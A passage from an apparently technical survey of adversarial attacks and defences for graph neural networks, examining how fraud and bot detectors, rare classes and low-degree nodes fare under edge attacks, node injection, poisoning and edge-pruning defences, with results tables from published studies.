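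Every node kept its neighbours, so changes in recall at different imbalance ratios come from the labels. On Cora, small-class recall fell from 58.3% at a ratio of 5 to 24.7% at a ratio of 20, while large-class recall rose from 85.8% to 89.9%. These changes fit the account of class-frequency bias, in which the boundary moves towards the small classes. But having fewer labels also makes the small classes' boundaries less reliable and leaves more nodes without a nearby labelled node of their own class, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects from the bias.

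The number of labels may matter as well as the ratio. On SportsFit, small-class recall fell only from 72.8% at a ratio of 5 to 70.1% at a ratio of 20. SportsFit is one of the benchmark's largest graphs, so a tenth of its largest class is probably still a lot of examples. Its classes may also be easier to tell apart, or its small classes may already have been small enough that the cuts removed few labels.

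Low recall on clean data makes attacks on rare classes harder to measure. A study that attacks only correctly classified nodes, as Ngo and colleagues do, leaves out more than half of the small-class nodes in Cora at a ratio of 10. The remaining nodes are the easiest to classify, so testing only them may make the class look more robust than it is.

### Do rare-class nodes also have few edges?

Zhu, Rui and Wang argue that they do, based on a random graph with two classes. If the rare class has $n_1$ nodes and the large class has $n_2$, and $p$ and $q$ are again the probabilities of same-class and different-class edges, the expected degrees are

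$$\mathbb{E}[d_{\text{rare}}] = n_1 p + n_2 q, \qquad \mathbb{E}[d_{\text{large}}] = n_2 p + n_1 q$$

When same-class edges are more likely than cross-class edges, rare-class nodes have a lower average degree because they have fewer potential same-class neighbours. In the nine-to-one example, where the rare class holds a tenth of the nodes, large-class nodes have 4.6 times as many edges on average. If they average 8.2 edges, rare-class nodes average 1.8, split evenly between the two classes. A typical rare-class node therefore has a small, mixed neighbourhood.

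The same formulas give the opposite result in a heterophilous graph, where edges between classes are more likely than edges within a class. Nodes in the rare class have more nodes from other classes to connect to, so the rare class has the higher average degree.

Both results assume that members of the rare class are no more likely to link to each other than members of the large class are, but real groups can differ in this respect. If rare-class nodes in the homophilous example were about eight times as likely to link to one another, they would also average 8.2 edges, 89% of them within the class. Flipping such a node in the averaging example would then take about three false edges, compared with one for the typical rare-class node before.

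Nodes in a rare class may connect mostly to each other, like papers in a small research field that mostly cite one another or bots that befriend one another. With enough labels, such a class may be more robust than a large class with sparse connections. A lone spammer with a thousand genuine contacts has a much higher degree but lacks this protection, because nearly all of those contacts belong to the other class. A model would have to learn from other known spammers that this pattern is suspicious.

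Studies of imbalance seldom examine class size and node degree together. *IGL-Bench* (Qin, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) defines one ratio for class sizes and another for the average degrees of well-connected and poorly connected nodes, and tests them in separate experiments. Guo and colleagues also report class size and degree separately.

Yun and colleagues divided nodes into four groups by class size and degree, and compared accuracy across them. On both Cora and Cora-Full, nodes with more than five edges had higher accuracy than nodes with fewer, in both rare and large classes. On Cora, having few edges was the greater handicap, since high-degree nodes in rare classes did better than low-degree nodes in large classes. On Cora-Full, the order was reversed, and a high degree did not always help in the smallest classes.

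These results show that low degree doesn't fully explain why models do badly on rare classes, and that a high degree can partly make up for belonging to one. It's unclear how much of the benefit comes from the number of neighbours, because Yun and colleagues didn't match the groups by how many neighbours shared the node's class. They also measured accuracy on clean data. Higher accuracy suggests that well-connected rare-class nodes have wider margins, but it doesn't show how many false edges it would take to change those nodes' predicted classes.

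## What attacks do to rare classes

An attack can hide every member of a rare class while barely changing a model's overall accuracy. Suppose a platform has 1,000 accounts and bots run 50 of them, or 5%. A perfect detector is 100% accurate. If an attack makes all 50 bots look like people, the detector is still 95% accurate, although it no longer catches anything. In general, if a class makes up a fraction $f$ of the test nodes and the other classes are unaffected, overall accuracy falls by

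$$f\,(r_{\text{clean}} - r_{\text{attack}})$$

where $r$ is the model's recall on the class before and after the attack.

Real detectors miss some bots even without an attack. If this one catches 40 of the 50 on the clean graph and 5 under attack, its miss rate (the share of bots it classifies as people) rises from 20% to 90%. The attack therefore adds 70 percentage points to the miss rate and lowers overall accuracy by 3.5 points.

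An attacker trying to cause as many errors as possible can lower overall accuracy by at most five percentage points by targeting a class that holds 5% of the nodes. Whole-graph attacks such as Metattack may therefore use most of their budget on other classes, and the overall accuracy that researchers usually report for them is a poor measure of the harm to rare classes. The benchmark by Guo and colleagues reports recall on small classes for clean graphs but only overall accuracy after random damage to features or edges, and it leaves out adaptive attacks. Most results for a single rare class come from fraud and bot detection, where the model's purpose is to find that class.

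### When the rare class is the attacker

Fraudsters control their own accounts, so they can easily link them to one another and fill in the profiles as they like. Links to honest users are harder to get. New links don't make a fraudster honest, so a successful attack always makes the classifier wrong. Fraudsters may have many links despite belonging to a rare class.

*Attacking Graph-based Classification via Manipulating the Graph Structure* (Wang and Gong, 2019), an early study of this problem, attacked a method that spreads reputation scores along edges instead of using a neural network. The method gives known fraudsters a positive score, known honest users an equal negative score and everyone else zero. It then repeatedly adds a fixed fraction of each node's score to its neighbours' scores, and treats any node whose final score is below zero as honest. Links to honest users therefore lower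 a fraudster's score.

Wang and Gong's largest graph came from Twitter and had 21 million users with an average of 25 edges each. Twitter had suspended 145,183 of the labelled users, and the other 2,566,944 were still active. Wang and Gong took suspension as a sign of fraud, so fraudsters made up 5.4% of the labelled users. The attacker picked 100 fraudsters and changed up to 20 edges at each.

The detector caught all 100 targeted fraudsters on the clean graph but missed 85% to 88% of them after the attack, depending on how the attacker had picked them. The same number of random changes hid only 1% or 2%. If the attack worked as well for every fraudster on the network and didn't affect honest users, overall accuracy would fall by less than five percentage points.

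The attack still worked when edges had realistic costs: 1 for an edge between two of the attacker's own accounts, 10 for an edge to a hijacked honest account, and 100 for an edge to any other honest account. The detector then missed 82% to 85% of the chosen accounts. In these tests, the attacker knew the whole graph, the training labels and the detector's settings. On Epinions, a network of product reviewers, the attack was nearly as effective when the attacker knew only a fifth of the honest users.

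The Epinions, Facebook and Enron email graphs contained no known fraudsters, so Wang and Gong copied each entire honest network and labelled the copy fraudulent, making half the users in each graph fraudulent. With randomly chosen targets, the detector's miss rate rose from zero to 78% on Facebook, 98% on Epinions and 100% on Enron. The Twitter result of 85% falls within this range, so the 5% class on Twitter was no easier to hide than the 50% classes on the other graphs. The detector trained on equal numbers of fraudulent and honest users in every graph, which removed any bias towards the larger class.

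The false edges also worked against a GCN that the attack wasn't designed for. On Facebook, they raised its miss rate from 5% to 54% for a connected group of targets. Nettack, which was designed for GCNs, raised it to 64%.

### Fraud gangs

In *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*, Choi, Kim and Whang (2024) attacked GNN-based fraud detectors. They assumed that fraudsters work in gangs and add fake nodes to hide all their members at once. Their evasion attack, MonTi, designs the features and edges of all the fake nodes together. The attacker can see the graph and some of the labels but has to plan the attack on a surrogate model.

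| | GossipCop-S | YelpChi | LifeIns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each node is | A news article | A review | An insurance claim |
| Nodes | 16,488 | 45,900 | 122,792 |
| Fraudulent | 23.6% | 14.5% | 1.0% |
| Average degree | 469 | 168 | 15 |
| Average gang size in the test set | 11.6 | 4.9 | 5.5 |
| Average fake nodes per gang | 52 | 25 | 19 |
| Average new edges per gang | 2,356 | 2,120 | 130 |

A gang in GossipCop-S is a set of fake news articles that the same user tweeted. In YelpChi, it is a set of fake reviews by the same user, or of the same product in the same month. In LifeIns, the insurer's experts grouped the claims into gangs.

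Few of the gangs can have consisted mainly of low-degree nodes, even in the graph where fraud was rarest. Under the budget rule, each fake node could have as many edges as the gang's members had on average, up to a ceiling of 47 in GossipCop-S, 84 in YelpChi and 7 in LifeIns. The fake nodes had about 45, 83 and 7 edges, so most of them must have been added for gangs whose average degree was at or above the ceiling.

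The next table shows the percentage of gang members that each model missed before and after the attack, with the increase in percentage points in brackets. The attacker used a GCN as the surrogate for every model. CARE-GNN, PC-GNN and GAGA are GNNs built for fraud detection. CARE-GNN and PC-GNN favour neighbours that resemble the node, while GAGA summarises neighbours in groups according to their known labels.

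| Model | GossipCop-S | YelpChi | LifeIns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 46.7 → 92.6 (+46) | 87.1 → 92.2 (+5) | 27.7 → 99.5 (+72) |
| CARE-GNN | 48.0 → 88.4 (+40) | 29.8 → 55.6 (+26) | 16.4 → 18.6 (+2) |
| PC-GNN | 55.6 → 89.4 (+34) | 59.1 → 94.2 (+35) | 16.2 → 19.8 (+4) |
| GAGA | 21.7 → 41.3 (+20) | 28.0 → 29.6 (+2) | 15.7 → 27.3 (+12) |

After the attack, the GCN missed about 92% of the fraud on both GossipCop-S and YelpChi. The attack caused about half of those misses on GossipCop-S. On YelpChi, the GCN had already missed 87% of the fraud on the clean graph, and the attack added 5 of a possible 13 percentage points.

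On LifeIns, this damage would barely change overall accuracy. The GCN caught 72% of the fraudulent claims before the attack and less than 1% afterwards. Since only 1% of claims are fraudulent, hiding all of them this well would lower accuracy by about 0.7 points if honest claims were unaffected. For the three fraud detectors, Choi and colleagues found that the error rate on nodes outside each gang changed by less than 0.1 points on every graph.

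The 2,438 gangs for GossipCop-S overlap heavily because many users can tweet the same story, so a widely shared fake article counts many times in the percentages.

Larger gangs were much easier to hide. Choi and colleagues sorted the GossipCop-S gangs by the number of articles in the gang or directly connected to it. The attack raised CARE-GNN's miss rate by 11 points for gangs with up to 10 such articles, 32 points for those with 11 to 1,000, and 44 points for those with more than 1,000. GAGA's miss rate rose by 12, 16 and 27 points for the same three groups.

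The attack budget here grew with the gang's surroundings. A gang in the smallest group got one fake node with at most nine edges, while one in the largest group got at least 50 fake nodes with up to 47 edges each. The result therefore shows what a gang can do if its resources grow with its connections, not that well-connected fraudsters are easier to hide with the same number of edges. It may not contradict the usual pattern, in which large neighbourhoods dilute an attack.

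Fake nodes could fool some detectors without carefully designed features. With features copied from randomly chosen articles, they raised CARE-GNN's miss rate on GossipCop-S from 48% to 78%. About three quarters of the articles are genuine, so most of the copies would have looked genuine. GAGA's miss rate rose by only four percentage points, so feature design mattered much more against GAGA.

### Hiding a bot with one fake follower

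In *My Brother Helps Me*, Wang, Nie and colleagues (2023) studied a much weaker attacker, who had no access to the detector and could add only one new account and one new edge to hide a bot. The new account also had to pass as human. It had no followers, profile text or tweets and had been active for at most 100 days, so anyone could set one up.

The attack was tested against four detectors on two Twitter datasets. The TwiBot-22 data consisted of five samples of about 50,000 accounts, of which about 9% were bots. On these samples, the detectors classified 74% to 94% of the target bots as human after the attack. On the older Cresci-2015 dataset, where 63% of accounts are bots, the figure was about 95% for every detector. The detectors recognised the new account used in the attack as a bot at most 13% of the time on TwiBot-22 and almost never on Cresci-2015.

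These success rates include any bots that the detectors would have missed without an attack, and Wang, Nie and colleagues don't give miss rates for the clean graphs. Ordinary error seems to make up a large part of the total on TwiBot-22, because accounts in the samples have about 40 edges on average, so a single new edge should often have little effect.

In one variant, the new account received a copy of the target bot's own internal representation instead of an optimised one. Against the two most resistant detectors, the copies did about as well as the optimised accounts, with success rates of 74% and 75%, compared with 75% and 74%, even though a near-copy of a bot shouldn't make that bot look much more human. Either almost any new neighbour without text is enough to hide a bot, or these detectors already missed many of the bots. Against a GCN, optimising the account raised the success rate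 from 86% to 94%.

### Attacks on a chosen class

Attackers can also aim at an ordinary class. *Node Injection for Class-specific Network Poisoning* (Sharma, Kukreja and colleagues, 2023) introduces NICKI, an attack that adds fake nodes before training to make the model misclassify as many nodes in one class as possible. NICKI chooses the fake nodes' features and edges while repeatedly retraining a surrogate GCN. On average, each fake node has as many edges as a typical node in the graph. The table gives a GCN's accuracy on the target class, which is the same as its recall for that class.

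| Fake nodes, as a share of the target class | Cora | Citeseer | Polblogs | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.9% | 74.0% | 93.2% | 93.5% |
| 3% | 67.4% | 66.3% | 81.6% | 89.5% |
| 7% | 50.7% | 56.3% | 76.6% | 75.3% |
| 10% | 43.5% | 55.0% | 76.6% | 82.1% |
| 15% | 39.8% | 45.3% | 65.2% | 78.0% |

On Cora, the error on this class was 18% without an attack, and the largest attack raised it by 42 points. Differences of a few points mean little here, because accuracy on Reddit was higher with 10% fake nodes than with 7%, and accuracy on Citeseer was sometimes higher with randomly wired fake nodes than with none.

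A second version of the attack disguises the fake nodes as members of the graph's largest class, so that whoever labels the training data will assign them to that class. The disguise made the attack much less effective. With 15% fake nodes, accuracy on the target class in Cora fell only to 72.1%.

The classes that Sharma and colleagues targeted in their main results weren't rare, since they chose only classes with at least 100 test nodes. The accuracies on Reddit are nearly all multiples of 1/526, which suggests that the target class had 526 test nodes, more than twice the average for Reddit's 41 classes.

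The number of fake nodes also grows with the size of the class. At 15%, the attacker gets 60 fake nodes against a class of 400, but only three against a class of 20. As with budgets that scale with a node's degree, this makes it hard to tell whether fewer changes would be enough to attack a small class successfully. The attack beat its competitors when Sharma and colleagues tried other target classes, but that comparison is between attacks rather than class sizes.

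The size of the class that nodes are pushed into also affects whether an attack succeeds. *Attack Graph Convolutional Networks by Adding Fake Nodes* (2018) tried to move groups of 100 nodes into a class chosen by the attacker, and succeeded more often when that class was larger. One of the harder classes to move nodes into was a Citeseer class with 249 of the graph's 3,312 papers. The study suggests that the attacked nodes have only weak links to a small class, so nodes from other classes influence the prediction more.

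A model's preference for frequent classes would have the same effect, since it makes nodes easier to move out of rare classes and harder to move into them. If the pattern holds for fraud detection, hiding a fraudster is easier than framing an honest user. Adding three fake nodes to move a single paper worked about 80% of the time whatever the destination class, so the difference may matter mainly when an attacker has to move many nodes at once.

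Label poisoning ought to be especially harmful to classes with few labels, but the usual attacks don't test this. In *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning* (Bissessur, Bal and Muehlebach, 2026), the attacker may change a fixed number of labels anywhere in the training set and tries to raise the total number of test errors. Neither the budget nor the goal depends on whether a class has five labels or 50. Such an attacker may even prefer to corrupt a large class, where each wrong label moves the boundary less but more test nodes lie near it.

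### Does rarity itself make a class easier to attack?

There is too little direct evidence to say whether attacks harm rare classes more than common ones. None of these experiments attacks a rare class and a common one in the same graph with the same budget and reports how many correctly classified nodes each loses. The fraud and bot studies attack only one class, and in the class-specific poisoning experiments the budget depends on class size.

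Comparisons between graphs don't consistently show that rarer classes are more vulnerable, and some suggest the opposite. Bots were easier to hide in Cresci-2015, where they are the majority, than in TwiBot-22, where they are rare. Fraud was rarest in LifeIns, but CARE-GNN and PC-GNN missed less of it there than on the other two graphs and lost only 2 to 4 points more under attack. The GCN, however, lost more on LifeIns than on either of the other graphs.

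These comparisons are weak evidence against the link too, because the graphs differ in much more than class size. On LifeIns, the attacker was allowed the fewest fake nodes and by far the fewest edges. Its features are also discrete, which limits the features a fake node can have. Wang, Nie and colleagues attribute the lower attack success on TwiBot-22 to more complex social networks and better camouflage among newer bots.

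Several of the detectors were also trained in ways that offset the class imbalance. Choi and colleagues used a training loss that gives extra weight to the rare class, and Wang and Gong trained on equal numbers from both classes. The results therefore apply more to detectors already adjusted for rare fraud than to a GNN trained on imbalanced labels without correction.

Researchers could test the effect of scarce labels directly by training a model on a graph, then retraining it with fewer labels for one class but the same nodes and edges. Attacking the same nodes with the same number of false edges in both cases would show how much the missing labels matter. The researchers would also have to count the nodes that the retrained model misclassifies before the attack, to separate those errors from the ones the attack adds.

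Studies of images offer some indirect evidence about poisoning. In *Long-Tailed Backdoor Attack Using Dynamic Data Augmentation Operations*, Pang, Sun and colleagues (2024) study backdoors in image classifiers trained on classes of very different sizes. The attacker adds a trigger, such as a faint pattern, to some of the training images and changes their labels to a chosen class. The trained model classifies normal images correctly but assigns any image with the trigger to that class.

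Pang and colleagues point out that if an attacker picks images to poison at random, few come from rare classes. With a 10% poisoning rate, a class of 5,000 images supplies about 500 poisoned examples, and a class of 50 supplies about five. The model then has little chance to learn that the trigger should override the rare class's features, so in this case having few examples makes the class's images harder to flip.

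The protection depends on the poisoned images being chosen at random, and an attacker could instead poison more images from the rare class. It also doesn't apply to attacks that add edges after training, because these don't need to change what the model learns. A fraudster planting a backdoor in a graph would have no reason to choose nodes at random, because the nodes they need to hide are all in the rare class.

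## Removing edges that do not fit their surroundings

False edges often look out of place. One may join two papers that share no words, or two parts of a graph with no other link between them. A structural consistency check scores how well each edge fits, then deletes or down-weights edges that fit poorly. Some checks compare the features of the edge's two nodes, while others compare the nodes' neighbourhoods or use the pattern of the whole graph.

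Removing edges that do not fit their surroundings helps low-degree nodes more than high-degree ones, but mistakes also harm them more. If one false edge is enough to change a node's predicted class, deleting that edge undoes the attack. But if a node has only one genuine edge, deleting it by mistake removes the node's only genuine neighbour.

### Comparing the features of two nodes

Jaccard pruning, introduced in 2019, cleans the graph before training. If $W_u$ and $W_v$ are the sets of words in two linked papers, their similarity is the number of words they share divided by the number that appear in either:

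$$J_{uv} = \frac{|W_u \cap W_v|}{|W_u \cup W_v|}$$

The method deletes the edge if $J_{uv}$ is at or below a cut-off. *Robustness in Text-Attributed Graph Learning* (Lei, Yi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark on graphs whose nodes carry text, tried cut-offs of 0.03, 0.05 and 0.1. Two papers with 20 words each and one word in common score 1/39, or about 0.026, so the method would delete the edge between them at all three cut-offs.

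This measure penalises nodes with little data. Suppose the new account's profile has three words and its colleague's has 60, including all three. Their similarity is 3/60, or 0.05, and a cut-off of 0.05 deletes the edge even though every word in the shorter profile matches.

GNNGuard, from 2020, checks the edges again in every layer of the GNN. It uses cosine similarity, which is 0.22 for the same two profiles:

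$$c_{uv} = \frac{h_u \cdot h_v}{\|h_u\|\,\|h_v\|}$$

Here $h_u$ is node $u$'s row of numbers in that layer. According to *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, the public code sets the weights in four steps:

1. It drops every edge with a similarity below 0.1.
2. It divides each remaining similarity by the node's total, so that they add up to one.
3. It gives the node's own features a value of $1/(N+1)$, where $N$ is the number of remaining neighbours.
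4. It takes the exponential of each value and blends the result with the previous layer's weights.

The layer then normalises these weights and averages as a GCN does.

Suppose a node has a genuine neighbour with a similarity of 0.5 and a false one with a similarity of 0.2. Before the blending and the final normalisation, the false neighbour gets 28% of the total weight, compared with 33% under plain averaging. Reweighting therefore helps only slightly here, and most of the protection has to come from the cut-off. If the cut-off removes the genuine neighbour and leaves the false one, the false neighbour's share rises to 62%, however weak its similarity is.

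### Comparing neighbourhoods

*Entropy defense-by-restore* (Lai and Zhou, 2025) extends GNNGuard by comparing the local structure of nodes. For each node, the method lists the degrees of the node and its neighbours, divides each by their total and sorts the results. In the paper's example, a node of degree 4 has neighbours with degrees 1, 4, 3 and 5. The total is 17, so the sorted list is 5/17, 4/17, 4/17, 3/17 and 1/17.

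They compare two nodes' lists, $p$ and $q$, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, taken in both directions:

$$r_{uv} = \sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{q_k} + \sum_k q_k \ln\frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

If the lists differ in length, the sums stop at the end of the shorter one. The structural similarity is $1 - r_{uv}/r_{\max}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest value for any pair in the graph.

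This score uses only degrees, so it contains no direct information about class. A person and a bot who each have two contacts can have identical lists of degrees. Attackers often choose low-degree false neighbours, which tend to resemble a low-degree target on this measure.

The pruning formula deletes an edge only if both its feature score and its structural score are low. A false edge between two nodes with similar lists would therefore stay, whatever their features. Compared with a feature check alone, the formula should delete fewer genuine edges but also miss more false ones. (The paper's text describes a stricter rule, under which an edge has to pass both tests to survive.)

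The method also adds edges to the nodes whose structural similarity to their neighbours, summed over all neighbours, is lowest. These are mostly low-degree nodes, because a node with one neighbour can't total more than 1, while a node with ten can total up to 10. Lai and Zhou acknowledge that the added edges may join nodes with similar structure but different features, and rely on pruning to remove such edges. Under the formula, however, an edge with high structural similarity does not get pruned.

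### Comparing an edge with the whole graph

Low-rank methods work on the graph's table of edges, the adjacency matrix $A$. Singular value decomposition breaks this table into a sum of simple patterns, ordered by how much of the table each one explains. GCN-SVD keeps only the $r$ strongest:

$$A \approx U_r \Sigma_r V_r^{\top}$$

The GCN then uses the approximation in place of the original graph. An edge inside a densely connected group keeps much of its weight because it fits the main patterns, while a stray edge between two sparse regions loses almost all of its weight. The idea came from the observation that Nettack's changes mostly affect the weaker patterns. A low-degree node's genuine edges may also belong to those patterns, and the approximation would then suppress them too. GARNET, from 2022, also learns a reduced-rank version of the graph and is intended to work on larger graphs.

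ProGNN combines several checks by learning the graph itself. While training the GNN, it adjusts the edge weights to make the graph sparse, low-rank and smooth (so that linked nodes have similar features), and it penalises large departures from the original graph.

Jia, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *KCES*, instead estimate how much each edge affects the difficulty of the learning problem. They group the nodes into as many clusters as there are classes and use the clusters as stand-in labels $y$. They also build a matrix $H$ that records how similar each pair of nodes is after one round of aggregation. The complexity of the graph is

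$$G = \frac{2\,y^{\top}H^{-1}y}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of nodes. It is high when nodes with similar surroundings have different labels. An edge's score is the absolute change in $G$ when that edge is removed, and the method deletes a fixed share of the edges, starting with the highest scores.

The score is an absolute value, so an edge that makes the problem harder can score as high as one that makes it easier. The theorem gives an upper limit on the error after an edge is removed, but this limit is higher for edges with higher scores, so it doesn't show that deleting those edges helps. The experiments are better evidence, because deleting high-scoring edges preserved accuracy better than deleting random or low-scoring ones, on both clean and attacked graphs.

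The score may also be too high for genuine edges at low-degree nodes, because removing one of two edges changes a node's average far more than removing one of 100. A rare class could have a similar problem if the clustering merges it with a larger class.

### Results against attackers who ignore the check

Jia and colleagues compared four of these methods under Metattack, with a budget of 25% of the edges. The attack altered the graph before each defence tried to clean it. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after the attack.

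| Method | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, no defence | 83.7 → 53.1 | 72.5 → 57.6 | 85.7 → 46.1 |
| Jaccard pruning | 82.7 → 75.3 | 73.0 → 70.1 | 86.2 → 84.2 |
| GCN-SVD | 78.2 → 61.9 | 69.6 → 66.3 | 84.5 → 82.8 |
| GNNGuard | 78.9 → 70.8 | 71.0 → 64.8 | 84.5 → 83.4 |
| KCES | 84.0 → 83.0 | 73.0 → 71.9 | 86.2 → 86.5 |

All four defences recovered much of the lost accuracy. GNNGuard and GCN-SVD also lowered accuracy on the clean Cora graph by about 5 percentage points, so users would get more errors even if nobody attacked.

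Two studies that attacked different kinds of nodes ranked Jaccard pruning and GNNGuard in opposite orders. Against Nettack on Cora, Jia and colleagues measured 76.7% accuracy for Jaccard pruning and 62.7% for GNNGuard, attacking only nodes with more than ten edges. Lai and Zhou chose targets by margin and at random, which on Cora mostly means low-degree nodes, and measured 51.5% for Jaccard pruning and 70.8% for GNNGuard. The difference in degree may explain the reversal, but the attacks also differed in strength, since the undefended GCN kept 57.8% accuracy in one study and 18.0% in the other.

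Ngo and colleagues found that GNNGuard was the most effective defence on the three citation networks in their benchmark. The table shows misclassification rates in per cent after one changed edge, averaged over all seven attacks.

| | GCN, evasion | GNNGuard, evasion | GCN, poisoning | GNNGuard, poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 26.7 | 7.4 | 29.4 | 8.2 |
| Citeseer | 25.4 | 3.9 | 29.9 | 4.5 |
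| Pubmed | 30.6 | 3.8 | 30.3 | 5.1 |
| Average | 27.6 | 5.0 | 29.9 | 5.9 |

GNNGuard misclassified an average of 5.01% of targets under evasion attacks and 5.92% under poisoning attacks. These averages limit how high its error rate at low degree could have been. A fifth of the targets were the lowest-degree nodes that the model had classified correctly, so even if every error fell on them, only about 25% of them would have been misclassified under evasion and 30% under poisoning.

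On Pubmed, the near-random baseline attack succeeded more often against GNNGuard than any of the optimised attacks, with a success rate of 6.5% for evasion. The optimised attacks probably chose false neighbours so unlike the target that the filter caught them.

GRAND, which trains the model on randomly altered copies of the features, was consistently the second-best defence. Defences generally helped less against stronger attacks. With a defence, Nettack's average misclassification rate fell from 49.1% to 32.2% for evasion and from 53.6% to 23.6% for poisoning.

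These rates can be misleading because they leave out the errors that a defence causes on clean data. The benchmark attacks only nodes that the defended model already classifies correctly. On Chameleon, one of the two heterophilous graphs, GNNGuard deleted every edge and had a misclassification rate of 0% under every attack. Changing edges can't alter its predictions there, as with the edge-ignoring model that Gosch and colleagues tested, so the rate would be 0% even if GNNGuard misclassified most of the graph before the attack.

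RUNG, which changes how the GNN averages each node's neighbours, was the best defence on Chameleon and Squirrel. After one edge was changed, its average misclassification rate was below 2% for evasion and 12% to 14% for poisoning, excluding errors made on the clean graph.

### Genuine edges deleted by mistake

If a check wrongly deletes each genuine edge with probability $p$, independently of the others, a node of degree $d$ loses all its edges with probability $p^d$.

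| Degree | 10% of genuine edges deleted | 60% deleted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 60% |
| 2 | 1% | 36% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 22% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 8% |
| 10 | Almost never | 0.6% |

A filter that wrongly removes 10% of edges isolates one degree-1 node in ten but only one degree-3 node in a thousand. Real error rates can be far higher. Lei and colleagues measured how well cosine similarity separates edges within a class from edges between classes on Photo, a network of products. Even with the best of five text encoders (models that turn text into numbers), a cut-off that removed 80% of the edges between classes also removed 60% of those within a class.

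KCES can also delete most of a graph's edges. In one analysis of Pubmed under Metattack, Jia and colleagues pruned 75% of the edges. If the attack had added 25% more edges, the pruning removed at least 69% of the genuine ones. Average accuracy still held up, perhaps because many Pubmed papers can be classified well from their features alone.

A feature check's mistakes are unlikely to be independent in practice. An account with a thin or unusual profile may look unlike all its contacts, so the check could delete all its edges. A higher degree would then protect the account much less than it does in the table.

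A GCN may still classify an isolated node correctly from its features. But the check can wrongly prune edges at any node, and it helps only the nodes that are attacked. Suppose isolation lowers a degree-1 node's chance of a correct prediction by 20 percentage points. If the check wrongly isolates 10% of degree-1 nodes, it lowers accuracy across all of them by 2 points on average. If an attack would lower the chance by 70 points and the check stops 80% of attacks, it prevents an average loss of 56 points per attacked node. The check then improves overall accuracy on degree-1 nodes only if attackers target more than about 3.6% of them.

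Lei and colleagues propose using separate cut-offs for training and prediction to reduce the drawbacks of removing edges. They choose the training cut-off using a score that gives 70% of the weight to keeping edges within a class and 30% to removing edges between classes. The score for the prediction cut-off weighs both equally. Guardual, their version of GNNGuard with two cut-offs, ranked first among the robust GNNs they tested against evasion attacks on edges. Both scores pool all the edges in the graph, so the large classes mostly determine the cut-offs.

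#### Restoring edges at low-degree nodes

Pruning can't help a node whose genuine edges the attacker has deleted. To test their repair step, Lai and Zhou attacked nodes with Nettack and then deleted one more neighbouring edge at random. The table gives the percentage accuracy on these nodes.

| Dataset | Degree | No defence | GNNGuard | Entropy-based defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 1–2 | 18.7 | 61.0 | 71.0 |
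| Cora | 3–5 | 11.5 | 65.5 | 70.5 |
| Citeseer | 1–2 | 18.7 | 63.0 | 66.9 |
| Citeseer | 3–5 | 13.8 | 69.5 | 69.1 |
| Cora-ML | 1–2 | 22.9 | 73.8 | 74.9 |
| Cora-ML | 3–5 | 12.5 | 76.0 | 74.4 |

The advantage over GNNGuard was greater at degrees 1 and 2 than at degrees 3 to 5 on all three graphs, as expected if the added edges are responsible. However, Lai and Zhou selected only 30 nodes for this test, so a difference of 10 percentage points amounts to three nodes.

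Under Metattack, their method scored 3 to 5 points higher than GNNGuard on the 1% of nodes with the lowest degree. On Cora and Citeseer, 1% is only 20 to 30 nodes, so the difference is about one node per graph. De2GNN, another defence aimed at low-degree nodes, also includes a pruning step.

#### Rare classes

Rare-class nodes tend to have more genuine edges to other classes, and a check for dissimilar neighbours will often flag those edges. Suppose a check deletes 10% of the edges within a class and 50% of those between classes. On PubMed, about 58% of the smaller class's neighbours are in other classes, so it would lose 33% of its genuine edges. The larger class has 15% of its neighbours in other classes and would lose 16% of its genuine edges.

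Losing those edges may help. The earlier rare-class node had ten neighbours of its own class, each scoring +1, and ten others, each scoring −1, and a single false edge scoring −3 could flip it. The same check would leave it with nine neighbours of its own class and five others on average, and the attacker would then need two false edges.

The outcome is less predictable when a node has only two neighbours, one from each class, but under these assumptions pruning helps more often than it hurts. The check has a 45% chance of removing only the misleading neighbour, a 5% chance of removing only the helpful one, and a 5% chance of removing both.

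The assumptions behind removing these edges fail when edges between classes are useful evidence, as with a spammer who is connected to a thousand genuine users. Deleting those edges because they join dissimilar nodes hides the behaviour that identifies him as a spammer.

None of these studies reports how many edges each class loses or compares accuracy by class after pruning. The closest evidence comes from the fraud-gang experiments by Choi and colleagues, where CARE-GNN and PC-GNN, the two detectors that favour similar neighbours, held up well on LifeIns but missed most of the fraud on the other two graphs after the attack. The attackers planned against an ordinary GCN, so favouring similar neighbours doesn't reliably protect a rare class even when the attacker ignores the detector's design. The results don't show how much of the harm came from deleting genuine edges.

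### Attackers who know about the check

An attacker who knows the rule can limit the search to false edges that pass it. Against Jaccard pruning, the attacker only has to skip pairs of nodes whose similarity is below the cut-off. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* reports that it took about half an hour to get a first version of this attack working. Lei and colleagues use the same idea against GNNGuard, considering only pairs of nodes above a chosen cosine similarity.

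The researchers took about three days to design an attack on GCN-SVD. They gave each node a score between 0 and 1 for how strongly it features in the patterns the defence keeps. A new edge keeps a fraction of its weight roughly equal to the average of its two nodes' scores. The scores add up to the number of patterns, so with 50 patterns and the 2,485 nodes in their Cora-ML graph, the average score is 0.02. An edge between two nodes with that score keeps about 2% of its weight, while an edge from one of them to a hub with a score of 0.9 keeps 46%. The attack therefore uses edges to hubs, and it cut GCN-SVD's accuracy on Cora-ML to below 24% by changing 2% of the edges.

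The study covered seven popular defences, including Jaccard pruning, GCN-SVD, ProGNN and GNNGuard. The researchers tuned each one to be as robust as possible without losing clean accuracy, then attacked it with full knowledge of the model and data. They measured robustness by the area under the curve of accuracy against attack budget. This score was 40% lower on average under adaptive attacks than under attacks designed for an undefended GCN. Almost half of the defences were less robust than a tuned, undefended GCN, and most of the others were about as robust.

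Models with higher clean accuracy also tended to be more robust in these tests, so there was no sign that losing accuracy to a defence makes a model more robust.

Adaptive attacks on GNNGuard relied more on deleting edges than attacks on most other models did, probably because GNNGuard can filter out false edges but can't restore deleted ones. Deletion is a particular concern for degree-1 nodes, since losing their only edge leaves them with no neighbours to average over.

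#### Later replies

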